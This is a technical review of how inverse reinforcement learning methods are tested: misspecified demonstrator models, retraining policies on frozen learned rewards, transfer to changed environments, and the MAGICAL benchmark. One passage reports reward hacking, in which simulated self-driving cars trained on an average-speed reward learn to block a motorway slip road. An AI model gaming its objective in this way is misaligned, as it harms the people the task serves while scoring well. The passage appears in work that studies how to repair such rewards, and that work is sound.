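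| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Cosine similarity to true weights | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 0.999 | 0.939 |
| 5 | 0.824 | 0.940 | 0.981 |
| 7 | 1.383 | 0.350 | 0.856 |

The loss starts at 1.386 with four equally likely candidates, so the most far-sighted driver revealed almost nothing about its reward. It merged in much the same way under all four rewards. The short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake when they cared enough about speed. The losses suggest how finely this separated the candidates. A split into two pairs would leave a loss of 0.693, and a split of one against three would leave 0.824.

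The last two columns come from a different IRL method, with returns scaled so that the best trajectory scores 1 and driving straight ahead at constant speed scores 0. Chan and colleagues started this method's search at the true reward weights to keep it from getting stuck in a poor solution. The reward was not hidden, so only the comparison between rows is informative. In the last row, weights that point in a very different direction from the true ones still produce a return of 0.856.

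### What a wrong assumption costs

These benefits disappear if the learner has the wrong model. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that always assumed a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 10. This mismatch between actual and assumed behaviour, called misspecification, did far more damage than irrationality had done when the learner knew about it, though they show the size of the effect only in plots. The result could even be worse than making no inference, because a misspecified learner can end up giving the true reward a lower probability than it started with. For example, if that probability falls from 1 in 64 to 1 in 1,000, the loss rises from 4.16 to 6.91.

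The five-cell corridor from the section on small worlds shows how a demonstrator's bias misleads a learner. Suppose cell 5 gives a reward of 1, cell 1 gives 0.6, and the discount factor is 0.9. An optimal agent in cell 2 goes right, for a return of 7.29 instead of 5.4. From the same cell, a demonstrator that plans only two steps ahead can't take cell 5 into account, so it goes left and stays in cell 1. A learner that assumes optimal behaviour must then infer that cell 1's reward is at least 0.81.

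More recordings would only strengthen this conclusion. Assuming a Boltzmann demonstrator would not help much either, because a mistake the demonstrator makes every time does not look like noise. A learner that modeled the two-step horizon would infer from the same move only that cell 1 gives some reward.

An imperfect model of the bias can still help. Chan and colleagues found that assuming the right type of bias with the wrong strength often gave much better results than assuming Boltzmann rationality. Confusing a short horizon with a low discount factor, both forms of myopia, also did less harm than ignoring myopia.

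### Learning the bias from data

Since testers cannot list every human bias, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, tried to learn the demonstrator's bias along with the reward. They used random 14 × 14 gridworlds with walls and seven cells that carry a reward or a penalty. They simulated six basic demonstrators: one optimal, one myopic, one overconfident, one underconfident and two hyperbolic discounters. One discounter walks into temptations, while the other foresees them and takes a longer, riskier route. They also simulated a version of each demonstrator with Boltzmann noise, for twelve in all.

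Their learner contains a value iteration network, a neural network that approximates value iteration and whose planning steps can change with training. Given a map and a reward, the network outputs a policy. In one version, the researchers trained it on 7,000 policies with known rewards to plan like the demonstrator. They then froze the network and adjusted the rewards for 1,000 other maps until its output matched the demonstrator's policies. Another version, which had no known rewards, started with a network trained to plan optimally and then adjusted the planner and rewards together.

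For comparison, they trained the same network to imitate an optimal or a Boltzmann agent, whatever the real demonstrator was. They also replaced the network with an exact planner. The score is the true reward that an optimal planner collects when it maximizes the inferred reward, as a percentage of the maximum true reward. The table gives averages over the demonstrators.

| Learner | Six without noise | Six with noise | All twelve |
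|---|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes optimal | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Network, assumes Boltzmann | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Network, learns the bias from known rewards | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Network, learns the bias without known rewards | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Exact planner | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

Learning the bias beat both fixed assumptions on average across the twelve demonstrators. But when the demonstrator was optimal, the exact planner reached 98.1%, while the two learned planners reached 86.9% and 86.2%. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning was much larger than the gain from learning the bias.

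That conclusion holds only for the noiseless demonstrators, where learning the bias gained almost nothing over assuming optimality and exact planning gained about nine points. On the plain Boltzmann demonstrator, which is noisy, the exact planner scored 8.7% and the network that had learned from known rewards scored 91.4%. A tester who used only noiseless demonstrators would have ranked the methods very differently.

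The demonstrator's biases also had little effect on the score. An agent can do nearly as well as possible on these maps by finding the best cell and staying there, so the learner mainly has to identify that cell. A demonstrator that eventually reaches it reveals which cell is best, even if it takes an odd route.

### Why some assumption is unavoidable

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone is not enough to infer a demonstrator's reward. They describe a demonstrator as a pair (p, R), in which the planner p turns the reward R into a policy. For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward, because a planner can ignore the reward and always output the same policy. Shah and colleagues therefore gave their learner either some known rewards or a planner that started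 out optimal.

One might hope to rule out such contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the pair, and show that at least three empty explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be:

- a planner that ignores rewards, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that maximises the immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator does;
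- a planner that minimises the immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the demonstrator does.

Flipping the sign of both the true planner and the true reward also leaves the behaviour unchanged and makes the description barely longer. Choosing the simplest explanation therefore can't distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proof, that the true explanation is more complex than the empty explanations because it must include the details of the person's biases.

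This ambiguity, unlike the ambiguity of a single environment, may remain even if the learner observes the demonstrator in many environments. The learner needs an assumption about the planner or the reward, and the observations cannot supply it. A tester should therefore find out which assumption a method makes and include demonstrators that violate it. If a method's inventors say it assumes nothing, the assumption is probably in the network's starting values or the training data.

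Predicting a demonstrator's behaviour well does not prove that a learner has found the reward. When Shah and colleagues trained the planner and reward together without the optimal starting point, the inferred rewards earned 2.6% of the maximum. Yet the same learner was the best at predicting an optimal demonstrator's actions on maps with the walls moved, with 72% accuracy. The exact planner predicted only 26% of the actions, although its rewards earned 98.1% of the maximum. Several actions are often equally good on these maps, which lowers all the accuracies.

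### The 2025 rerun

In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) used the same gridworlds but dropped the planner. They trained a network on examples with known rewards to map a demonstrator's policy directly to the demonstrator's reward. For all twelve demonstrators, the network scored close to the ceiling and matched or beat the version of Shah and colleagues' method that learns from known rewards. The trouble in 2019 therefore came from the approximate planner, which a learner can avoid if it has enough labelled examples.

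They also tested simulated robot arms with demonstrators that were wrong in more extreme ways. In one task, the arm had to pick up an object and move it to a goal, but the demonstrator only reached towards the goal. A policy trained on the inferred reward covered 82% of the distance to the goal on average, compared with 90% for one trained on the true reward. Behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL made no progress.

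This approach requires a large set of tasks with known rewards. On the same task with a different demonstrator, which circled a wrong position, the score was 0.78 with 1,280 training tasks and 10,000 labelled states for each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states.

The test is also circular in a new way. Schwarzer and colleagues' guarantee requires the demonstrators in training and in use to behave alike, and a simulation can meet that condition by generating both with the same program. A harder test would train the network on myopic demonstrators and then test it on overconfident ones.

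### Wrong about what the demonstrator knew

A demonstrator can plan perfectly and still mislead the learner if the two have different information. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she has not noticed the cheap one. A robot that assumes she compared them will infer that she prefers to pay more.

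In the gridworld tests, learners that were wrong about which options the demonstrator had considered typically did no harm, with a median regret of 0, but the worst kind of error could push the learner towards the opposite of the true reward. In one case, the demonstrator considered only paths that ended at the goal, all of which crossed lava. The learner believed the demonstrator had also rejected a path that avoided lava but never reached the goal. The regret was 0.666 relative to an agent whose learner knew the real options.

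The recordings can also lack something the demonstrator saw. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe doctors who give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to the rest. If the data omit blood pressure, the doctors seem to give B to three out of four identical patients. A learner that assumes a Boltzmann demonstrator with β = 1 would conclude that B is worth log 3, or about 1.1, more than A for everyone. A tester can reproduce this fault by deleting one input from the recordings after the demonstrator has used it.

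### A grid of demonstrators and assumptions

It is best to run every learner on several demonstrators and, where the method allows it, under several assumptions.

| Demonstrator | Learner assumes optimal | Learner assumes Boltzmann | Learner knows the true program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Matched: checks the inference | Cost of expecting mistakes that never happen | Same as "assumes optimal" |
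| Boltzmann, low and high β | Cost of treating slips as preferences | Matched: checks the inference | Same as "assumes Boltzmann" |
| Myopic or overconfident, no noise | Cost of ignoring the bias | Cost of treating the bias as noise | Best achievable result |
| The same, with noise | Cost of ignoring bias and noise | Cost of ignoring the bias alone | Best achievable result |
| Optimal, with one input deleted from the recordings | Cost of the missing input | Cost of treating its effect as noise | Restore the input: best achievable result |

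Start with the matched cells. If a method fails there, its results in the rest of the grid cannot be blamed on the assumption.

For a biased demonstrator, the next score to check is that of the learner given the demonstrator's true program. If its inference is exact and it still scores badly, the behaviour does not contain enough information about the reward, as with the driver who planned seven steps ahead, and a better model of the demonstrator would not help. If it scores well, the gap between it and the other learners in the same row shows how much the wrong assumption lowers their scores. Scores should be compared within a row because some demonstrators reveal more about the reward than others.

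The experiment should use the same inference code in every cell, as Shah and colleagues did for their networks, so that differences between programs do not cause differences between cells. The experimenter should also check that each bias changes the demonstrator's behaviour on the chosen maps, because a cell meant to be mismatched is effectively matched if the bias has no effect.

A useful baseline ignores the recordings and acts on the average reward under the prior. In any cell that scores below this baseline, the demonstrations did harm. It also helps to run each cell with few and with many recordings, since regret should fall with more data in a matched cell but may level off in a mismatched one.

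Adding better demonstrators does not necessarily remove such an error floor. In the easier of the two portal tests by Kim and colleagues, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, and the twentieth was optimal. Maximum entropy IRL still had to fit all twenty at once, and its error fell only from 0.594 to 0.330. The error of the method that allowed for each demonstrator's shortfall fell from 0.428 to 0.002.

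## Scoring a reward by training a new policy on it

Shah and colleagues could score inferred rewards with an exact planner because their gridworlds were small. On a robot, the tester has to train a policy by reinforcement learning to find out what behaviour a reward leads to. Adversarial methods already come with a co-trained policy, which learned alongside the reward, and many papers report its return. Testing the reward itself takes more work:

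1. Freeze the inferred reward, so that nothing updates it any more.
2. Train several new policies on the frozen reward, each from random starting weights and with its own random seed, without the demonstrations.
3. Measure the return of each new policy under the true reward.
4. As a control, train further policies on the true reward with the same algorithm, settings and number of steps.

Gleave and colleagues call this the rollout method and trace it back to the earliest work on IRL. The method is slow. Training one policy took them about 16 minutes on PointMass, a simple task in which an agent moves along a line, so scoring five rewards with three seeds each would take over four hours. The training time may explain why many papers evaluate only the co-trained policy.

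### Why the two policies can differ

The co-trained policy learns from a sequence of rewards, each of which only has to improve the policy's current behaviour, so it never has to learn from the final reward alone.

In the same five-cell corridor, suppose every episode starts in cell 3. Early in training, the inferred reward favours cell 5 and the policy learns to go right. From then on, neither the policy nor the demonstrator visits cell 1, so no data keep the reward low there, and later updates to the network may raise it to 1.1. If that happens, the co-trained policy still goes right, for a true return of 8.10. A new policy tries both ends and earns 8.91 under the frozen reward by going left, against 8.10 by going right. It therefore settles in cell 1, where its true return is 0.

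Gleave and colleagues measured a much larger gap of this kind in PointMaze, a MuJoCo task from Fu and colleagues in which a point mass must get around a wall to reach a goal. They trained nine PPO policies on the true reward, chose the best as the demonstrator and gave AIRL 100,000 steps of its behaviour. AIRL's results vary a lot between runs, so they ran each of its two variants five times and kept the run with the highest true return. They also learned one reward by regression on true reward values and another from preferences that a program generated from the true reward.

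They then trained nine new policies on each frozen reward for a million steps, both in the original maze and in one with the wall moved. A policy trained in the original maze runs straight into the moved wall. The table gives average true returns, with 95% intervals in brackets. Values closer to zero are better.

| Reward | Co-trained policy | Retrained, original maze | Retrained, unseen maze |
|---|---|---|---|
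| True reward | | −5.19 (−6.04 to −4.46) | −6.59 (−7.14 to −5.82) |
| Regression | | −5.47 (−6.26 to −4.70) | −6.30 (−6.83 to −5.63) |
| Preferences | | −5.57 (−5.90 to −5.26) | −5.04 (−5.22 to −4.88) |
| AIRL, state-only | −5.43 | −27.3 (−27.3 to −27.3) | −22.7 (−22.8 to −22.7) |
| AIRL, state-action | −5.05 | −30.7 (−31.7 to −29.9) | −29.0 (−29.8 to −28.0) |

The co-trained policy of state-action AIRL did slightly better in the original maze than the policies trained on the true reward, but the policies retrained on the reward it learned did worse than all the others. The order of the two AIRL variants reverses between the columns. In DERAIL, the state-action version scored higher on most tasks, but DERAIL does not retrain, so this reversal is a reason for caution about its results.

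PPO solved the maze with the true reward in the same number of steps, so the task was not too hard for it. Gleave and colleagues suggest that the AIRL rewards were reasonable for the moves the co-trained policy made but not for the different moves of a policy that starts from scratch. Both AIRL rewards were also far from the true reward as measured by a distance between reward functions that needs no policy training (explained in a later section).

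Comparing methods is less fair than comparing columns, because the methods learned from different data. Regression and preference learning received fresh transitions, labelled according to the true reward, for 10 million and 5 million steps respectively. AIRL learned only from the demonstrator's successful runs and its own policy's attempts.

### More training, worse rewards

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, looked for the causes of such failures. Their experiments concern preference-based learning, not IRL. As with preference learning in DERAIL, the clips come from the co-trained policy, and a simulated judge compares them in pairs. The judge prefers clip 1 with probability

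P = exp R(clip 1) / (exp R(clip 1) + exp R(clip 2)),

where R is the true return of the clip. A clip whose return is higher by 1 therefore wins 73% of the time.

They used the seals version of HalfCheetah, whose observations include the robot's position, so a missing position input could not cause the failures. Each run used 2,000 comparisons of 50-step clips. They varied only how long the co-trained policy trained between rounds of comparisons, up to a total of 8 million steps. For each training budget, they learned ten rewards and trained five new policies on each reward, for a total of 50.

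A larger budget raised the return of the co-trained policy but lowered the return of the retrained policies. A tester who compared only the returns of co-trained policies would have chosen the budget that produced the worst rewards.

McKinney and colleagues offer a hypothesis based on the clips. With 8 million steps, the policy was so skilled that nearly all the clips had high true returns. With 1 million steps, the clips covered the whole range. The 8-million-step reward was therefore trained on little data about the transition from bad running to good, and every new policy starts out running badly. The same could happen in IRL, where the demonstrations come from an expert and the co-trained policy increasingly resembles it, but McKinney and colleagues did not test this. Failure is not inevitable in IRL, since they cite f-IRL, a 2020 method whose retrained policies matched the expert.

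A second experiment, on a 20 × 20 grid, shows how missing data can distort a learned reward. A wall with a two-cell gap separates an inside room from an outside one, and the agent earns reward for staying inside. The co-trained policy mostly stayed inside, so the reward network had little data about the outside room and sometimes assigned very high rewards there by accident. McKinney and colleagues calculated the retrained policies directly instead of training them, so low returns could not be due to failed training. With a single reward network, some retrained policies did much better than their co-trained counterparts, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

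An ensemble of five networks removed the failures. Each network learned from a different resample of the comparisons, and the average of their outputs, after rescaling, served as the reward. Suppose the best inside cell is worth 10 and one network wrongly gives an outside cell 14, while the other four give it 2. The average for the outside cell is 4.4, so the agent has no reason to go there. Averaging doesn't help if all five networks make the same mistake. With the ensemble, every retrained policy did at least as well as its co-trained counterpart. The co-trained policies' performance hardly changed, so their returns would not have shown that the ensemble was an improvement.

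The effect of the training budget did not appear in a smaller, 10 × 10 grid. McKinney and colleagues also note that HalfCheetah's true reward is very simple, and that the failures others have seen in more complex tasks may have different causes.

### When the policy training is at fault

A low retrained return can be a false negative, where the inferred reward is sound but policy training failed to optimise it. Training policies on the true reward as a control helps detect this. If they also score badly, the task is too hard for the algorithm or the training was too short, and the test is weak evidence about the inferred reward. The Sort task in DERAIL was such a case for PPO.

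Atari results show how much the control can change how we interpret a learned reward's score. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained reward networks by regression on the true rewards of two games, using frames that displayed the game score. They then trained PPO policies for 10 million steps on the true or the learned reward, with the game score displayed or removed. The last column divides the second return by the first.

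| Game | Return, trained on true reward | Return, trained on learned reward | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, score displayed | 360.3 | 141.9 | 39% |
| Breakout, score removed | 258.5 | 90.1 | 35% |
| Seaquest, score displayed | 1,746 | 712 | 41% |
| Seaquest, score removed | 934 | 540 | 58% |

In Seaquest, removing the score made the learned reward much noisier, and the return of the policy trained on it fell by 24%. The noise may not have caused this drop, because the return of the control policy, trained on the true reward, fell by 47%. Either something other than the learned reward made the task harder, or the runs varied by chance. Michaud and colleagues give one return per case, without intervals, so chance is a real possibility.

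Policies trained on a learned reward can outscore the control, which is trained on the true reward. In the unseen PointMaze, policies trained on the preference-based reward reached −5.04, while those trained on the true reward reached −6.59, and the intervals do not overlap. No reward can describe the task better than the true one, so the learned reward was probably easier for PPO to optimise. A sound reward may also fail even though the control succeeds, because shaping leaves the best policy unchanged but an unhelpful potential can make that policy harder to find.

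Scoring both the retrained policy and the demonstrator under the inferred reward therefore helps distinguish a wrong reward from failed training. In the corridor, the retrained policy gets 8.91 under the inferred reward and the demonstrator gets 8.10, but the retrained policy's true return is 0, so the training worked and the reward is wrong. If the retrained policy had got only 3 under the inferred reward, the training would have failed, because the demonstrator's policy scores higher. A low true return would then be weak evidence against the reward.

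The scale of the reward can also cause false negatives, because settings such as the learning rate work well only for a certain range of reward scales. For this reason, McKinney and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Dividing by the standard deviation does not change which policy is best. Subtracting the mean doesn't either in HalfCheetah, where all episodes have the same length, but it could bring back termination bias in Hopper.

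### When a wrong reward passes

A false positive is a wrong reward that leads to the right behaviour in the test environment. Gleave and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that can reach three states. Suppose the states' true values are A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, and the inferred values are A = 3, C = 2 and B = 1. While the agent can reach A, it goes there under either reward and the regret is 0. If something blocks A, the agent trained on the inferred reward goes to C and gets 1 instead of 2, so the regret is 1. More seeds or longer training would not reveal the error, because the order of B and C has no effect while A is reachable.

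Michaud and colleagues found a false positive in a gridworld where the goal appears at random in the top left or bottom right corner. The true reward is 1 when the agent covers the goal and 0 otherwise. They fitted a network to the true rewards along an expert's paths, which should be easier than inferring a reward from behaviour. To find out what the network had learned, they measured how strongly its output depended on each pixel and then fed it images they had edited by hand.

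| Edited image | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| No goal anywhere | 0 | Close to 1 |
| Two goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Close to 0 |
| Many goals, agent on one of them | 1 | Negative |

The reward network had learned to output 1 when no goal was visible, which in training happened only when the agent stood on the goal and hid it. Michaud and colleagues then trained new policies in a world with goals in both corners. At least one goal was always visible there, so the learned reward was about 0 when the agent reached a goal and slightly negative elsewhere. Reaching a goal still gave the highest learned reward, and the new policies earned almost the same true return as policies trained on the true reward.

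Even retraining in a changed environment therefore did not reveal the fault. Michaud and colleagues describe a change that would reveal it, which is to add an object that removes all goals when the agent touches it. An agent trained on the learned reward would head for that object and get a true return of 0.

The Atari rewards had a similar problem. In Breakout, the learned reward depended mostly on the ball's position, a sensible feature, but in Seaquest it depended mostly on the displayed score. This is because Seaquest updates its score display at the moment of the reward, while Breakout updates it one step later. With the score displayed, the two learned rewards did about equally well relative to their controls, at 39% and 41%, so retraining did not distinguish the reward based on the ball from the one based on the score.

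A tester can use pixel sensitivity to find out which feature a reward depends on and then build an environment in which that feature is misleading. It cannot replace retraining, because it also detects changes in the reward that do not affect behaviour, as the two-goal world shows.

A retraining score can also miss faults because it measures too little of the behaviour. In *Does Latent Context Help?*, Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026) learned rewards from 3,186 voyages of cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. Nobody knows the crews' true rewards, so the researchers froze each inferred reward, trained new PPO agents on it and counted how often the agents reached their destination. Agents trained on the AIRL reward reached it in 59.1% of episodes. But when the researchers generated complete routes to compare with the real voyages, AIRL's routes were at least 12 times too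 long. A simpler, linear reward produced the most realistic routes but did worst at training new agents.

### Training for longer

Some errors in a reward appear only when a policy optimises it for long enough. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, tested this on hand-written rewards that they had repaired by adding a correction learned from simulated preferences. One of the original rewards, for a fleet of self-driving cars, was the average speed of all traffic, while the hidden true reward was based on travel time. Cars trained on the original reward learned to block a motorway slip road, which kept the traffic on the motorway fast.

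Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues then trained new policies on the frozen, repaired rewards with different seeds, citing the failures that McKinney and colleagues had found. They trained these policies for more steps than they had used during the repair. Performance in the traffic task and in a pandemic simulation stayed the same or improved. In a third task, giving insulin to a simulated patient with diabetes, the new policies were close to optimal at the original training length but got worse with much more training.

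They advise training a new policy for as many steps as the repair used. That is reasonable if nothing else changes, but a more efficient algorithm might reach the harmful behaviour within that many steps. Their check used only three seeds, so it is better evidence that repaired rewards can survive retraining than of how often they do.

### Retraining in current papers

Some recent IRL papers do train new policies on the learned reward. *Hybrid-AIRL* (2025), for example, trains separate agents on it and tracks their return under the environment's own reward. For poker, it also pits these agents against a control group trained on the game's payoff.

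*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) presents a method that does not alternate between updating a reward and a policy, so there is no co-trained policy to report. The paper scores its rewards by training soft actor-critic policies on them in a maze and a simulated kitchen. For two harder tasks, including one with a robot hand, it instead measures how accurately the reward separates good trajectories from bad ones. This avoids rejecting a good reward because policy training failed, but it can miss errors that a new policy might expose. Training optimises a new policy for whatever the reward scores highest, which may be behaviour that appears in neither set of trajectories.

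### What to report

A retraining test has two sources of chance, the IRL run that produced the reward and the training of each new policy. Suppose a tester runs the IRL method n times and trains m policies on each reward. If σ_R is the standard deviation between rewards and σ_P the standard deviation between policies trained on the same reward, the standard error of the average score is

√(σ_R² / n + σ_P² / (nm)).

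With σ_R = 0.2 and σ_P = 0.1, the same 50 retrainings give very different precision:

| Rewards learned | Policies trained on each | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.065 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.032 |

Learning more rewards therefore helps more than training more policies on each, although the tester needs at least two policies per reward to separate the two sources of chance. Treating the 10 × 5 design as 50 independent results would give a standard error of 0.032, half the correct value. The tester can get a sound bootstrap interval by resampling whole IRL runs, each with all its policies. The narrow intervals for AIRL in PointMaze come from nine policies trained on a single selected reward, so they do not cover the variation between AIRL runs.

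The choice of average matters too. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report an ordinary mean over three seeds in their main comparison. To check whether the differences were due to chance, they added six seeds, dropped the two best and two worst of the nine results, and averaged the rest, because a few extreme runs can dominate an ordinary mean. But in a retraining test, the extreme runs may be the failures the tester is looking for. If seven policies score 0.95 and two score 0, the trimmed average is 0.95 and the ordinary mean is 0.74. It is best to report every score, or at least the share of policies that failed.

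An evaluation should report the co-trained return, the retrained return and the control on the true reward together. It should also plot the true return throughout retraining, and continue retraining well past the length used while learning the reward, because a single number would have hidden the decline in the insulin task.

Finally, a write-up should state which function was frozen, including the checkpoint and any rescaling. For AIRL, this can be the state-only part g, which is meant to be reusable, or the full f, which includes the shaping term. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues tested both the standard form of AIRL and a version that uses the discriminator's raw output as the reward, and results for one need not hold for the other.

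## Retraining in a changed environment

If an inferred reward just reinforces copying the demonstrator's actions, a policy retrained on it in the same environment can still get a high true return. A transfer test retrains the policy in an environment where the demonstrator's old behaviour no longer works, so copying that behaviour gets a low true return.

Fu and colleagues show the difference with three states. From state S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and the agent then returns to S. Under the alternative reward below, the agent is rewarded when it chooses an action instead of when it returns to S.

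| Move | True reward | Alternative reward |
|---|---|---|
| S, action a | 0 | 1 |
| S, action b | 0 | −1 |
| A back to S | 1 | 0 |
| B back to S | −1 | 0 |

An agent takes action a under either reward. If the effects of the two actions are swapped, so that a leads to B, the true reward favours b. The alternative still rewards a, so an agent trained on it loses 1 on every round trip. The alternative is a shaped version of the true reward only while a leads to A.

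### Why a state-only reward should transfer

AIRL's guarantee applies only when the true and inferred rewards both depend on the state alone, not on the action taken. It also requires the states to be linked closely enough.

Suppose the inferred reward differs from the true one by an error φ(s) but leads to the same behaviour. Some potential f must then satisfy

φ(s) = γE[f(s′) | s, a] − f(s)

for every action a. The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. When moves have certain outcomes, every state that the agent can reach from s in one step must therefore have the same potential. Fu and colleagues call two states linked if the agent can reach both from some third state in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If all states are linked, f is the same everywhere and the error is a constant. They call this the decomposability condition.

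A chessboard on which the agent must move to a neighbouring square at every step violates the condition. Every move changes the colour of the agent's square, so no link joins the two colours. With γ = 0.9, a learner could add −1 to the reward of every white square and 0.9 to that of every black one without changing the best policy, because the additions have the same discounted total along every path from a given square. If the agent could later stay put, the additions would raise the total reward for staying on a black square forever by 9 and lower it by 10 for a white one. Letting the agent stay put during the demonstrations as well would link the colours and rule out this error.

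Fu and colleagues also state the converse, that a reward which works under all dynamics must depend only on the state. This holds for rewards that depend on the state and action, but not for shaping computed from the state the agent actually reaches. Ng, Harada and Russell had proved that such shaping does not change which policies are optimal under any dynamics.

### The moved wall and the disabled legs

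Fu and colleagues first tested the idea on random MDPs with 16 states and four actions, where the true reward was 1 in one state and 0 elsewhere. State-only AIRL recovered the reward, and a policy retrained on it after they replaced the transition probabilities was optimal. When AIRL learned a state-action reward instead, the retrained policy did only slightly better than random actions.

They then ran two larger tests. In PointMaze, the way round the wall was on the left during training and on the right afterwards. In the second test, they disabled and shrank two of the Ant robot's legs. The healthy Ant ran sideways, while the disabled one had to turn to face forwards and crawl on its hind legs. Qureshi, Yip and Boots repeated both tests in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). All figures are mean true returns over five runs.

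| Trained on | Maze, Fu | Ant, Fu | Maze, Qureshi | Ant, Qureshi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | −8.45 | 315.5 | −4.98 | 432.7 |
| AIRL, state-only | −8.82 | 130.3 | −8.07 | 175.5 |
| AIRL, state-action | −31.2 | −41.4 | −19.28 | 46.1 |
| Nothing new: GAIL's old policy | −29.9 | −58.8 | | |

The last row shows the return from memorised behaviour after the change. In the maze, state-only AIRL closed 98% of the gap between that score and the return of the policy trained on the true reward, but on the Ant it closed only 51%. The state-action reward closed almost none of the gap in either task. A state-only reward doesn't guarantee success. GAN-GCL, an older adversarial method that classifies whole trajectories, scored −41.8 and −43.4 with one. But GAN-GCL also did badly on most tasks without any change, so Fu and colleagues had little reason to expect its rewards to transfer.

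The Ant's true reward includes a penalty for large torques, which a state-only reward cannot express. Qureshi and colleagues attribute the weaker result to this, because their retrained Ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over. Their own method learns a state-action reward and discourages the policy from overfitting to the demonstrations by favouring states from which the agent has more influence over what happens next. It scored 348.4 on the disabled Ant, twice as much as state-only AIRL. So restricting the reward to states, as the proof requires, can also remove part of the true reward. The restriction also lowered performance without transfer. On the unchanged Half-Cheetah, Fu and colleagues' state-only version scored 891.9, while their state-action version scored 1839.8.

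### Why later attempts failed

*Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2020) presents a version of AIRL that reuses old experience to train its policy. The reward it learned failed to teach the disabled Ant to walk, and its maze results varied widely between runs. The paper suggests that the leg sizes in Fu and colleagues' custom Ant may have made relearning easier.

The results conflict most sharply on the maze. State-only AIRL fell short of the control on the true reward by 0.4 in Fu and colleagues' experiment, 3.1 in Qureshi and colleagues' repeat, and about 16 in Gleave and colleagues' repeat. The reward in Gleave and colleagues' repeat did at least as badly in the original maze, so moving the wall cannot be the main cause of the shortfall there.

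Implementation details may explain more. In an appendix, Fu and colleagues warn that rewards from the end of training are hard to optimise from scratch, because the reward "forgets" the signal it gave earlier policies. To reduce this, they trained the discriminator on samples from the current and previous 20 iterations. They also made the reward term g a linear function and used a neural network only for the shaping term h. Unlike a network, a linear function can't produce an isolated false peak in an unvisited region. A test that uses a network for g is therefore evaluating a more fragile method, even if it has the same name.

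The algorithm that trains the policy is another possible explanation, since Fu and colleagues used TRPO and Gleave and colleagues used PPO. *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) and *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) both find that this choice affects transfer. They recommend learning the reward with PPO and then retraining with soft actor-critic, because rewards learned with soft actor-critic transferred poorly. PPO alone is therefore unlikely to be the explanation.

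Episode length could matter too, because the constant that AIRL leaves undetermined can cause termination bias. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to start from the set-up that worked and change one detail at a time.

Published comparisons on the Ant also need careful reading. *f-IRL* (2020) reports a return of 232.5 for its method on the disabled Ant and 130.3 for AIRL. But 232.5 is the result from its best seed with up to 50 demonstrations, while 130.3 is identical to Fu and colleagues' average over five runs. The same comparison lists GAIL at −29.9, which is the score Fu and colleagues reported for the maze, not the −58.8 they reported for the Ant.

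### MAGICAL

The maze and the Ant each combine one task with one change. Toyer, Shah and colleagues (2020) built a more systematic test in *The MAGICAL Benchmark for Robust Imitation*. A robot with a gripper moves around a two-dimensional workspace containing coloured blocks and goal regions, which it observes through images. The eight tasks include pushing a block to the opposite corner, arranging blocks in a line and sorting them into clusters by colour.

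People supplied the demonstrations, always from the same starting arrangement. The testers then altered that arrangement in seven ways:

- Jitter moves the robot and objects by up to 5% of the possible range.
- Layout places them at random.
- Colour and Shape each randomise one property of the blocks.
- CountPlus changes how many blocks there are, along with their colours, shapes and positions.
- Dynamics slightly alters friction and motor strength.
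- All combines every change that suits the task.

A program scores each episode from 0, for doing nothing, to 1, for a perfect demonstration. In the simplest task, the score is 1 if the robot ends inside the goal region and 0 otherwise. Unlike a reward in an MDP, the score can depend on the whole episode. All variants of a task have the same fixed length, which prevents termination bias. Since the demonstrators were people, the score reflects what the testers wanted from them, not a reward that a program had maximised.

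Toyer and colleagues gave each method ten demonstrations per task and trained it with five seeds. These are mean scores over all tasks:

| Method | Unchanged | Jitter | Layout | Colour | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| GAIL | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| GAIL, fixed camera | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.50 |
| GAIL, trained on all tasks at once | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

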